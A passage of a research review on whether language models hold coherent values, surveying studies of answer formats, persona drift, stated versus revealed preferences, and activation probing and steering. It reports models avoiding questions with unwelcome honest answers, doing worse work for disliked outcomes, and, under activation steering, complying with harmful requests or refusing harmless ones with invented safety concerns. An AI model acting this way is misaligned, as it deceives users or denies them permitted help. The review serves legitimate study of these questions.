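Researchers questioned answer formats before the utility surveys appeared. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied how researchers gave language models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with fixed answers. Most studies had forced the models to pick one. The models answered differently when they weren't forced, and their answers also changed with the method of forcing, the phrasing of the statements, and whether open-ended replies were allowed. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the questionnaire on the grounds that a model leans the same way politically on different tests. Both can be right, since a model can lean left on every test while its answers to single items change.

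In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) measured how much the answer format changes models' answers. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the numbering, so that 1 meant "Not at all important" instead of "Very important", or asked for the text of the answer instead of its number. Neither change should matter, yet the average answer often moved by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

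The team then returned to GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country. For every pair of the 11 countries in the original exchange-rate survey, they asked it to compare saving one person from the first country with saving one person from the second. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the team added a fifth point, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

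Khan and colleagues conclude that the answers are largely products of the question format. But some countries still came out ahead on the four-point scale, where an indifferent model should have favoured none overall. Favouring one label wouldn't explain this, because the team averaged the two orders, which would have cancelled the effect. The forced answers therefore seem to reveal a leaning that the model hides when it can answer "No preference". A person asked outright whose life matters more might also reply "neither", whatever their leanings.

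The re-test doesn't supply a corrected exchange rate, because it averages ratings of one life against one life and never varies the number of people. Varying the number would show whether "No preference" means that GPT-4o values the lives equally or that it declines to rank them. If it values all lives equally, it should prefer saving two Americans to saving one Japanese person. If it still answers "No preference", it is declining to rank the options.

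Answer format still affects the preferences that more capable models express. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes an experiment with four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When choosing between two gambles, the models tended to take the one with the better chance of a smaller prize, but when asked in a separate session to price each gamble, they gave the riskier one the higher price. These answers imply opposite rankings, a reversal that psychologists have long observed in people.

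The article's example is slightly wrong. It treats an 80% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $1,400 as equal in expected value, but the first is worth $240 and the second $280. By that measure, a model that priced the second higher would be correct, and its mistake would be choosing the first, though the two answers would still conflict. According to *Framing Matters* (2026), instructions and written reasoning help, but neither makes models robust to framing in every setting.

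### Assigned roles and how long they last

Giving a model a role can change its ranking almost completely. Mazeika and colleagues compiled 150 US policy proposals and had Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 politicians and party averages. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders correlate at 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who is also on the American left, but at 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. By the formula above, the first pair would disagree on about 6% of comparisons and the second on about 46%, close to the 50% expected from unrelated rankings. The same model can therefore produce several orderly rankings, depending on a single line of the prompt.

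Shard theory predicts that choices will change with the role, but a good text predictor would change them anyway. The comparison also involves only one model, so it can't show whether more capable models separate the roles more sharply. They probably should, since predicting people involves telling them apart, so greater sensitivity to roles could be a sign of skill, unlike greater sensitivity to typos. Studies of the network's internal activity could test whether the roles share any machinery for evaluating options.

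A role can also change the answers without making them accurate. Khan and colleagues told models to answer opinion questions as a typical person from each of 15 countries. The distance between the models' answers and the human answers was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries' answers. After an optimisation program tuned the prompts, the ratio was still 1.94. On average, then, a survey from another country would be a better guide to a country's opinions than a model playing a respondent from that country.

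Their hiring experiment used more ordinary roles. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters to stress opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated the letters in the role of a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant. The role changed the ratings significantly on three of six cultural dimensions, with effects of 0.29 to 0.37. Switching between four-, five- and six-point rating scales, an irrelevant change, had effects of only 0.03 to 0.09 by the same measure.

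Khan and colleagues treat the change of role as a trivial variation and the resulting shifts as instability. But a hiring manager and an applicant want different things from a letter, so the shifts could equally reflect values that depend on context. The prompts also differ in more than the role. The hiring manager works for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", while the applicant's prompt mentions career aspirations. One of the three affected dimensions is long-term versus short-term orientation, and a model could be responding to those phrases.

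Roles and assigned values tend to fade over a conversation. In an experiment from *VALUEFLOW* (2026), the first message of a 100-turn conversation told a model either to strongly value or to strongly reject benevolence. In both cases, the instruction's influence weakened and the answers drifted towards neutral. *Model vs. User* (2026) reports drift even without such an instruction. The models tended to express a value strongly in their first reply and then settle at a milder level, closer to what the simulated user was arguing for. The effect was particularly large for Qwen3 14B.

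Neither pattern fits a ranking that stays fixed throughout a conversation. But the drift towards neutral suggests that the default assistant has tendencies that return as the conversation moves further from the opening instruction. The drift may also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' departures from a user's instructions eventually stop growing and that reminders reduce them, though following instructions isn't the same as holding a value.

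The best comparison between models comes from *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), in which simulated characters with assigned values talked to one another. By the stricter of two criteria, 1.9% of the characters drifted when GPT-4o played them and 6.4% drifted when Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, played them. The more capable model may be more stable, but the study measures drift from a character's first two conversations, so a character that never took on its assigned values can still count as stable.

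### Changing the task without changing the role

Role-play experiments don't show whether a model's own choices change when nobody asks it to be someone else. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* by having the model make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A line before the options set the task, and a line after them told the model to reason within that task before answering "A" or "B". A neutral version contained only the question. Unlike the software log, the writing task gives the model a reason to choose differently.

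In the first experiment, five models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were factual (which is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy). For each model and trait, the team tested whether two contexts produced different winners, and found a significant difference in 37% of the 300 tests.

On Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of tests. Two controls had much less effect than this meaningful change: paraphrasing made a significant difference in 3 of 30 tests (10%), and changing the temperature did in 8 of 150 (5%), which is about what chance alone would produce. The effect of the task also had a consistent direction. All five models ranked countries of the Global South higher than usual when writing the video script, and countries of the Global North higher than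 usual under the neutral question. Random errors wouldn't produce the same pattern in models from four companies.

The second experiment repeated the utility survey with 50 outcomes in different contexts. The rankings from these contexts correlate at 0.96 on average, yet 61% of the outcomes change rank significantly between at least two contexts. Within the human lives category, the average correlation falls to 0.88, and for Qwen3 30B the two least similar contexts correlate at only 0.42. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

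Trhlik and colleagues report that context-sensitivity seems to grow with capability, with Llama 3.1 8B the least sensitive model and Claude the most. Their other measures make this less clear:

| Model | Rank changes that are significant | Average change in rank | Median shift in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0% | 2.7 places | 1.69× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4% | 1.5 places | 2.15× |
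| Qwen3 30B | 29.4% | 3.0 places | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 17.6% | 2.9 places | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.0% | 2.6 places | 3.68× |

The share of significant changes depends on both the size of the changes and how noisy the model's answers are. A small shift can be significant in a model that answers consistently but go undetected in one that answers erratically. The larger Llama model changes less on average than the smaller one (1.5 places compared with 2.7), but more of its changes are significant (17% compared with 12%).

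The last column gives the ratio between the largest and smallest exchange rates across the five contexts, for the median pair of outcomes. This ratio rises with capability, but because it compares the extremes of five noisy estimates, it would be above 1 even if context had no effect. Large utility gaps are also hard to measure in a decisive model, because an option that wins 99% of the time and one that wins 99.99% of the time will usually both win all 20 votes. The table therefore doesn't establish that more capable models are more sensitive to context, but it is evidence against the idea that the sensitivity is disappearing, since Claude, the most capable of the five models, doesn't have the lowest figure in any column.

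Some of these shifts have little to do with values. Trhlik and colleagues argue that context matters most where a question has no objective answer, and across all five models it affected answers in 40% of tests on matters of taste and 31% on matters of fact. Claude's answers, however, changed more often on fact, with significant changes in 14 of 20 tests on democracy and life expectancy and 19 of 40 on taste. A country's life expectancy doesn't depend on whether the model is writing a school essay, so the task must also affect how Claude recalls or weighs facts. A preference might shift with the task because it depends on those facts.

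The team also acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user wants. Someone who asks for a Reddit post may expect it to sound like Reddit. A text predictor would write it that way, and so would an assistant that always wants to be helpful. Such an assistant would produce five different rankings even though its single goal stayed the same. The experiment would support shard theory more strongly if the models' training history predicted which way each task shifts their choices.

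The data could still test one version of the theory. Suppose two shards make fixed bids and the task changes only their weights, as in the first of the four rules for combining bids. An outcome's utility in any context is then a weighted average of the same two numbers. If moving from the neutral question to the Reddit post raises one outcome by 0.4 and another by 0.2, then moving from the neutral question to the video script must also change the first by twice as much as the second. Trhlik and colleagues have published the fitted utilities and more than 1.2 million individual choices, so anyone can check whether the shifts keep these proportions. If they do, a few influences with changing weights would explain the context effects, although this wouldn't show that reinforcement had formed those influences.

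## Whether stated preferences carry over into behaviour

Changing the task or the role can reorder a model's answers, but the model still never has to act on them. If its ranking of options is a value system in the ordinary sense, it should also affect which tasks the model takes on, what it advises and how well it works. Several teams tested this in 2026, and their results depend largely on which behaviour they measured.

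### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model named its choice on the first line of its reply and started the task on the next line, so the choices are revealed preferences in the strict sense.

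In one experiment, the models chose between a short version of a task and a long one with twice as many items. Three tasks were tedious: converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. Three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the 200 questions came from the question-and-answer website Quora. The remaining experiment used 180 work tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark based on real occupations. To save money, the team cut off answers to these tasks after 300 tokens, but the models weren't told this before they chose.

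More capable models produced fewer cycles on the questions. The logarithm of the cycle rate correlates at −0.67 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark score. Its correlations with six alternative measures, including release date, range from −0.64 to −0.82. The trend that Mazeika and colleagues found in stated preferences therefore also appears in newer models that have to act on their choices.

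In the replication, as in the original, greater decisiveness could explain some of the fall in cycles, because Wang and colleagues count cycles in the models' raw choices and preference strength also rises with capability (r = 0.51).

A tendency to choose options by their position could explain more of the trend. The team randomised the order of the options, so a model that always took the first one would produce as many cycles as a model choosing at random. Without the six models with a strong position bias, the correlation on questions is −0.60 (p = 0.02), but the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, is −0.43 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13). On the work tasks, removing seven biased models leaves a correlation of −0.25 (p = 0.42). With only 13 models left, that result is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.70 to 0.35, so it neither confirms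 the trend nor rules it out.

Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because a model with cyclic choices is incoherent whatever the cause. That makes sense for judging whether the model can be exploited. But the filtered results are more relevant to whether values become more coherent, since a habit of choosing the first option isn't a value.

Some of the apparent effect of capability may be an effect of reasoning. The six lowest-scoring models all answered without reasoning first, while the six highest-scoring models could all reason before they chose. The models that never reason also have much larger position biases, about four times those of the other models on the work tasks.

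### Tedium and "leisure"

Some of the preferences are hard to explain by what developers train models to do. At the same length of output, the models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This tedium aversion, as Wang and colleagues call it, correlates with capability at 0.83 among the nine models that always reason and at 0.58 (p = 0.10) among the nine that never do. A preference for using fewer tokens can't explain it, because the comparison holds length fixed. Developers also have no obvious reason to encourage it, since many people want AI to do their tedious work.

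But a tendency to avoid mistakes might explain it. Suppose a model converts each temperature correctly 99% of the time. It will get a whole list of 80 right 45% of the time, but a list of 160 only 20% of the time. Metaphors have no correct answer, so a longer list of them carries no such risk. Training that rewards correct answers could therefore produce a preference for short tedious tasks without any aversion to tedium. Comparing easy and error-prone tasks that are equally repetitive would help separate the two explanations.

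The models' preference for "leisure" is even stronger. The team asked each model to write 20 essays on topics of its choice, and another model labelled the tone of 84% of them "contemplative". Llama 3.3 70B then wrote questions that could have prompted such essays, including one about what makes fungi so special. The team added 20 of these questions to the 180 from Quora in the survey. Nearly every model preferred them to every other category, including requests to explain a concept or fix a problem.

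What the models write when left alone helps to predict which questions they choose. But Llama, another language model, wrote the leisure questions, while people wrote the others, and the models may prefer Llama's style. The team could check this by having Llama also write questions from the models' routine answers.

Wang and colleagues describe such preferences as emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. This is awkward for shard theory, according to which a model's reinforcement history should explain its values. The theory fits another of their findings better, that models avoid questions to which the honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect is 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. The theory would predict this avoidance if human raters marked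 down unwelcome answers during post-training, but nobody outside the companies can check whether they did.

The study can't show whether stated and revealed preferences agree, because the models didn't also rank the same tasks without having to do them.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

A more direct test is to offer a model something it says it wants. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first asked seven models to compare outcomes like those in Mazeika and colleagues' survey, such as saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people of a given religion. Utilities fitted to these comparisons predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject.

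The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two entries without seeing the outcomes. If the model tried harder for outcomes it ranked higher, the entry for the preferred outcome should have won more often.

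Zhou and Ackerman also ran comparisons that changed other parts of the prompt, to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice. The results, which leave out ties, were as follows:

| Entry | Compared with | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make the greatest possible effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
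| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome had no reliable effect for any model on any of the four tasks. On more than half of the pairs, the judges couldn't agree on a better entry or called a tie. The top of the interval, 53.6%, is 3.6 points above chance, while the effort instruction was 26.8 points above. If preferred outcomes do improve the work, their average effect is probably less than about a seventh of the effort instruction's.

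Larger differences in utility didn't reliably help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays. Essays for preferred outcomes were also no better than those for the neutral outcome used as the baseline for the effort instruction, so the models weren't already doing their best for every outcome.

The effort instruction may not show that the models were holding anything back. It asked for the strongest essay possible, and the models used more words and rarer ones. The instruction lengthened incident reports by 66 words on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two. The models may have been following an instruction about style rather than trying harder. *do llms have desires*, a post about the study, reports that a similar instruction didn't improve scores on maths, science and coding benchmarks, where longer and more elaborate answers don't score higher.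 The writing tests therefore show that quality can change, but not that the models have spare effort they could use to get something they want.

A commenter on the post suggests that the models could tell the competition was fake. The reply is that harmful outcomes did affect the models' work in the same kind of prompt, and that their written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This only partly answers the objection, because a model trained to refuse help with bioweapons might do worse work for a bioweapons sponsor even if it believed the sponsor was imaginary. Another commenter asks how people would perform in the same test. A human comparison would show how large an effect to expect, but the study doesn't include one.

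### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Models' stated preferences predict the advice they give much better than the effort they make. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five unnamed frontier models for the UK AI Security Institute. The models compared 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and also ranked half of them directly. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. In separate conversations, the models advised a user which of two recipients to support. The ranking implied by this advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the ranking from the preference questions.

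Such close agreement may just mean that the questions are nearly the same. A model answers both "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" by choosing between the same two recipients. The team also acknowledged in the request for advice that the decision was subjective, which they say may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The advice still matters, because a model that ranks recipients unfairly could misdirect donations just by answering honestly, even if it doesn't want anything.

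All five models also refused more often to give donation advice about recipients they ranked low, so users could get less help for reasons they don't know about. The low ranking may not cause the refusals, however, since a model might both rank an organisation low and be reluctant to comment on it because it is controversial.

The link to performance is much weaker. In one test, models answered questions for a user who was competing in a reading quiz and would donate the prize to a named recipient. Two models answered slightly more accurately for recipients they preferred, one showed some sign of the opposite, and two showed no clear difference. In the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Slama and colleagues found no significant effect on harder tasks that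 involved web research or hacking challenges, but they ran too few trials to rule out a small effect.

### Reported costs and actual decisions

Models also describe their own priorities inaccurately. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave models medical cases and asked for the probability $p$ that the patient had a certain illness. Separately, the models had to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. If $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed illness and $c_D$ the cost of deferring, the expected costs are

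$$\text{diagnose} = (1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad \text{rule out} = p\,c_{FN}, \qquad \text{defer} = c_D$$

Suppose the penalty is 5 for a missed illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of illness is 30%, the expected penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing it, 1.5 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. It should diagnose the illness when the probability is above 50% and rule it out when the probability is below 10%.

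The team used a random utility model to estimate the costs that best fitted each language model's decisions, and also asked the model what costs it would use. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the probabilities, gives the decision the model made. For the last column, the team added the model's own earlier probability estimate to the prompt and fitted the costs again.

| Model | Costs it reports | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs with its probability in the prompt |
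|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the team chose them to match the decisions. Their match rate may also be inflated where a model nearly always defers, as happened in some of the tests. If a model defers in 80% of cases, a deferral cost close to zero will match at least those 80%, even if the model never weighs false alarms against missed illnesses. Still, the costs that GPT-5 reports with minimal reasoning match fewer than a quarter of its decisions, so they predict its behaviour poorly.

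The last column is more relevant to shard theory. The probability in the prompt came from the model's own assessment of the same case, so it added no medical evidence. Yet the models deferred less when given it, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. Yamin and colleagues conclude that a prompt about probabilities can also change a model's effective preferences. Context-dependent weights would produce this pattern, but so would a model that doesn't work out the probability when the prompt omits it, because skipping that step could look like a different attitude to risk.

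The team call these decisions revealed preferences, but they are still hypothetical by the stricter definition used for Wang and colleagues' tasks, because no patient received a diagnosis.

### Games and another meaning of incoherence

Preferences can also fail to carry over from a survey to a game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers outside a game to estimate how much they cared about their own payoff, their partner's payoff, inequality and the environment, then predicted their choices in the game's final round. The predicted and actual outcomes differed most clearly in the models' own payoffs. Poor planning can't explain this mismatch, because the final round has no later rounds to plan for, so the preferences that the models expressed outside the game don't fully describe how they play.

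*Beyond Mimicry* (2025), by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, used a game in which a model earned points but faced a penalty, such as being shut down, if it earned the maximum. Slama and colleagues take the result to show that most models lack unified preferences. Wang and colleagues count these choices as stated preferences, since the model wouldn't actually be shut down. On that view, the result shows that models with orderly answers about kayaks and pandas can be much less orderly when the tradeoff involves their own operation, but it doesn't show a gap between what models say and what they do.

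*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses "incoherence" for a different property, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which is how much its answers vary between attempts. In the simplest case, the average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. If the correct answer is 10 and a model answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half, its average answer is correct, so all of its error comes from variance and its incoherence is 100%. A model that always answers 12 has the same squared error but an incoherence of zero. A model that repeated the same preference cycle every time would likewise have no variance, while a model with one stable ranking and noisy answers would have a lot. The paper's incoherence scores therefore can't show whether cycles become rarer with capability.

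### Judgments or dormant values

Forced choices may create part of the gap. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier studies of stated and revealed preferences for relying heavily on forced choices. These can make a slight leaning look like a preference, and we shouldn't expect a slight leaning to improve an essay. But Zhou and Ackerman compared outcomes from opposite ends of each ranking, with an average utility difference of about 2.2, so slight leanings can't explain their result.

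Stated rankings may be judgments about what is good that don't motivate the model. A model could learn from text that people value saving lives more than receiving a kayak, and report this when asked, without being inclined to work towards saving lives. If so, its ranking should predict its other judgments, such as donation advice, but shouldn't affect the quality of its work, whatever the setting or stakes. The results on advice and writing fit this well. Zhou and Ackerman draw a similar conclusion and argue that apparently misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. This is too reassuring if the model's job is to make judgments, such as when a charity asks it which patients to help first.

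The alternative, which is closer to shard theory, is that models' values guide action only in contexts like those where training reinforced them. This predicts strong effects on behaviour in some tasks and none in others. Developers routinely train models not to assist with harmful projects, but they probably seldom reward better writing when a sponsor promises to save pandas. Models should then do worse work when the outcome is harmful but no better work when it would save pandas, which is what Zhou and Ackerman found. Their main comparison also showed one sign of an effect, in the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps, where the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. According to *do llms have desires*, that effect came entirely from the policy proposals and seems to reflect worse work for disliked policies, not better work for preferred ones.

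This supports the idea that some influences on behaviour depend on context, but it isn't evidence that the survey measures them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests could lower the quality of its work even if the ranking had no influence. To separate the two, researchers could take outcomes that a model ranks equally low and compare those that resemble requests it was trained to refuse with those that don't, such as saving a single cockroach. If only the first kind made its work worse, the ranking wouldn't be causing the drop in quality.

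Wang and colleagues' results count against the broader claim that models have no preferences that affect what they do, because the models took on the tasks they chose. But those preferences are about the work itself, so a model that consistently avoids long lists of Roman numerals might still have no tendency to work harder when that would lead to a better world.

Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress their other preferences whenever they work for a user. In terms of shard theory, a strong helpfulness shard would be active in almost every task and would outweigh the rest. They also consider that the rankings may be learned associations too shallow to have much effect on behaviour. To test this, they propose varying the amount of helpfulness training or using tasks where it is unclear what would help the user. If preferred outcomes began to improve a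 model's work as its helpfulness training was reduced, that would favour suppression. If they had no effect at any level of training, that would favour shallow associations.

A shard theorist could still explain a complete lack of effect by saying that the relevant shard was inactive, but this is only useful if the theory predicts which tasks should activate it.

It is also unclear whether stated preferences affect behaviour more strongly in more capable models. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models available because of the cost, and Slama and colleagues didn't disclose which models they tested. Slama and colleagues think that models could act on their preferences more as those preferences become more coherent, but that larger models' preferences could equally become more coherent without affecting behaviour more strongly.

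## Evidence from inside the models

Behavioural experiments can't easily show whether a stated preference is only a judgment or a value that the task didn't activate. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token, and change them to see the effect.

### Reading utilities from activations

A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to predict something, such as the utility of an outcome. Researchers fit the weights on some examples and test them on others. If the predictions are good, the activations contain that information.

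Mazeika and colleagues trained probes on the activations for individual outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility in their Thurstone model. The probe on the best layer predicts choices more accurately in larger models, and its accuracy approaches that of utilities fitted directly to the choices.

Some of this improvement is expected because weaker models' choices are noisier. The narrowing gap between the probe and the directly fitted utilities is better evidence, since the same noise limits both. It suggests that a large model has information about how it would rank the kayak before it processes the alternative.

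But the model may not use that information when it chooses. The activations for an asteroid strike presumably represent death and destruction, and a probe could combine these into a utility that the model never computes. A probe might also recover the length of a description, even if length never affected a choice. Because the utilities come from one question template, the probes can't show whether the same information would guide choices in another role or task. Researchers have to edit a network's activations to find out what information it uses.

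### The search for shards in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which Turner supervised, is the most direct search for shards. It studied a far smaller network, with 3.5 million parameters, that moves a mouse through mazes. Another team had trained the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right of the maze.

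When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse went to it in some mazes and headed for the top right corner in others. They studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the split predicted where the mouse would go with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

A mouse with fixed values could still go to different places in different mazes. If it valued the cheese and the corner by fixed amounts and disliked walking, it would skip cheese that was too far away. Two other results are harder to explain this way. The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the mouse's choice even after the team accounted for the number of steps, although the mouse can't walk through walls. The team's earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner,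 Mini and colleagues, 2023), also shows the mouse making a detour of four squares for cheese in one maze but refusing a detour of two in another, where the cheese is farther from the top right. A mouse that valued cheese and disliked each step by fixed amounts would accept the shorter detour if it accepted the longer one.

Turner had used shard theory to predict the effect of straight-line distance before the project began. The theory also fits the stronger influence of cheese near the top right, where the reinforcement happened. It did less well on a fourth factor, the distance from the point of divergence to the corner, which had the opposite effect to the one the team expected. They later attributed this to a statistical artefact. The straight-line effect may also be partly due to the network's design, because its layers pass information only between neighbouring parts of the image.

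#### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through the network, one layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with positive values at the location of the cheese. When they replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze, the mouse's most likely move at the point of divergence changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

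The team could also steer the mouse by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large positive value. This often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze, though it worked less well far from the usual route to the top right. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

In another experiment, the researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. When they subtracted this vector from the activations as the mouse moved, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese, but adding the vector had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner strengthened the corner's pull on the mouse, while subtracting it had no effect. The researchers could weaken the cheese's pull and strengthen the corner's at the same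 time, which suggests that the two are at least partly separate.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals that depend on context. A commenter on the blog post objected that one of the channels may encode a belief about where the cheese is, not a desire for it. The objection has merit, because changing that belief would redirect any cheese-seeker, whether it had one goal or several. The team replied that different channels seem to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. That would be closer to what shard theory describes, but the team also admitted in the post that they didn't yet understand how the rest of the network uses the channels.

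No one appears to have published a comparable search for shards in a language model. The closest work looks for preferences in general and tests whether a model's different personas share them.

### Fixed, reweighted or separate values

A model could represent its values in three ways. It could compute one fixed value for each option, whatever the context. It could compute several values for each option and let the context set their weights, as in the first of the four rules for combining bids. Or it could represent its values separately for each context, in different activations, and switch between them. Shard theory is compatible with the second and third, but not with a trained agent that has had one fixed value for each option from the start.

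Suppose researchers train a probe in one context, such as ordinary chat, and find the direction in activation space that best predicts the model's preferences there. They can then test that direction in a second context, where the model's choices are different:

| Test in the second context | One fixed value | Shared values, reweighted | Separate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the probe | It still gives the old ranking | It follows the new ranking | It says little about the new ranking |
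| Push one option along the direction | The model chooses it more often | The model chooses it more often | Little effect |
| Erase the direction | Choices become erratic | Choices become erratic | Little effect |

Even if a model's values start out separate, the network must combine them or select one before it answers "A" or "B". In the earlier example, two shards produced total bids of $w$, 0.6 and $1-w$ for A, B and C. A probe trained on those totals could still find one direction that worked in every context. A shared direction therefore counts against values that stay separate all the way to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model has only one value. Any shards would be earlier in the network.

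### One preference direction across personas

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ran two of these three tests on language models in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to complete, drawn from 6,000 that included maths problems, stories and harmful requests. They fitted utilities to the choices, then trained a probe to predict each task's utility from the activations at the end of its prompt.

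On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the team left a topic out of training, the correlations on that topic were still 0.83 and 0.87 overall. A probe on a separate text-encoding model, which represents what a task is about, did worse. Gemma's and Qwen's activations therefore seem to contain information about preference beyond the subject of the task.

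#### Following a change of mind

The probe's scores also shifted when the prompt changed the model's preferences. After instructions such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese", the shifts in scores for cheese-related tasks correlated at about 0.95 with the shifts in the model's choices. In a subtler test, the team changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography from liking a subject to finding it dull. Of 50 tasks, the one on that subject had the largest change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Both versions of the sentence mention the subject, so the probe can't just be detecting a matching topic.

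These results rule out a fixed value for each task, at least along this direction. Another test used a prompt describing a persona, Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty. The team read the probe after a reply that carried out a request. Harmful requests scored 4.5 points lower than harmless ones on the same topic with the default assistant, but 1.2 points higher with the evil persona. The text-encoding model's scores didn't reverse, although its gap shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0.

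The evil persona reversed the gap only in Gemma, and only after a reply. At the end of the request in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, it narrowed the gap without reversing it.

#### Pushing a choice

To test whether the direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time with the strongest push against it and about 99% of the time with the strongest push towards it. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The team chose the range of strengths after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but that choice is unlikely to explain such a large swing.

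The same direction, trained only on the default assistant, also worked when Gemma played six other characters. On average, the chance of choosing the favoured task went from about 5% to 95%. Even the evil persona picked a harmless task over a harmful one when the team pushed it that way, so the direction doesn't simply make the model obey its persona prompt.

It might instead be a general signal for "pick this one". Any system that makes choices needs such a signal, whatever its values, and altering it would change the choice but not the values behind the choice. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every explanation based on how prominent a task is in the context.

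The effect extends beyond choosing between tasks. Pushing all of the tokens in a prompt along the direction raised the default assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Pushing the other way made it refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns. A positive push made the evil persona's open-ended replies more evil, but didn't measurably do the same to the default assistant's. What the direction promotes therefore depends on the character the model is playing, as one would expect of a signal that combines values from elsewhere in the network.

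#### How much the personas share

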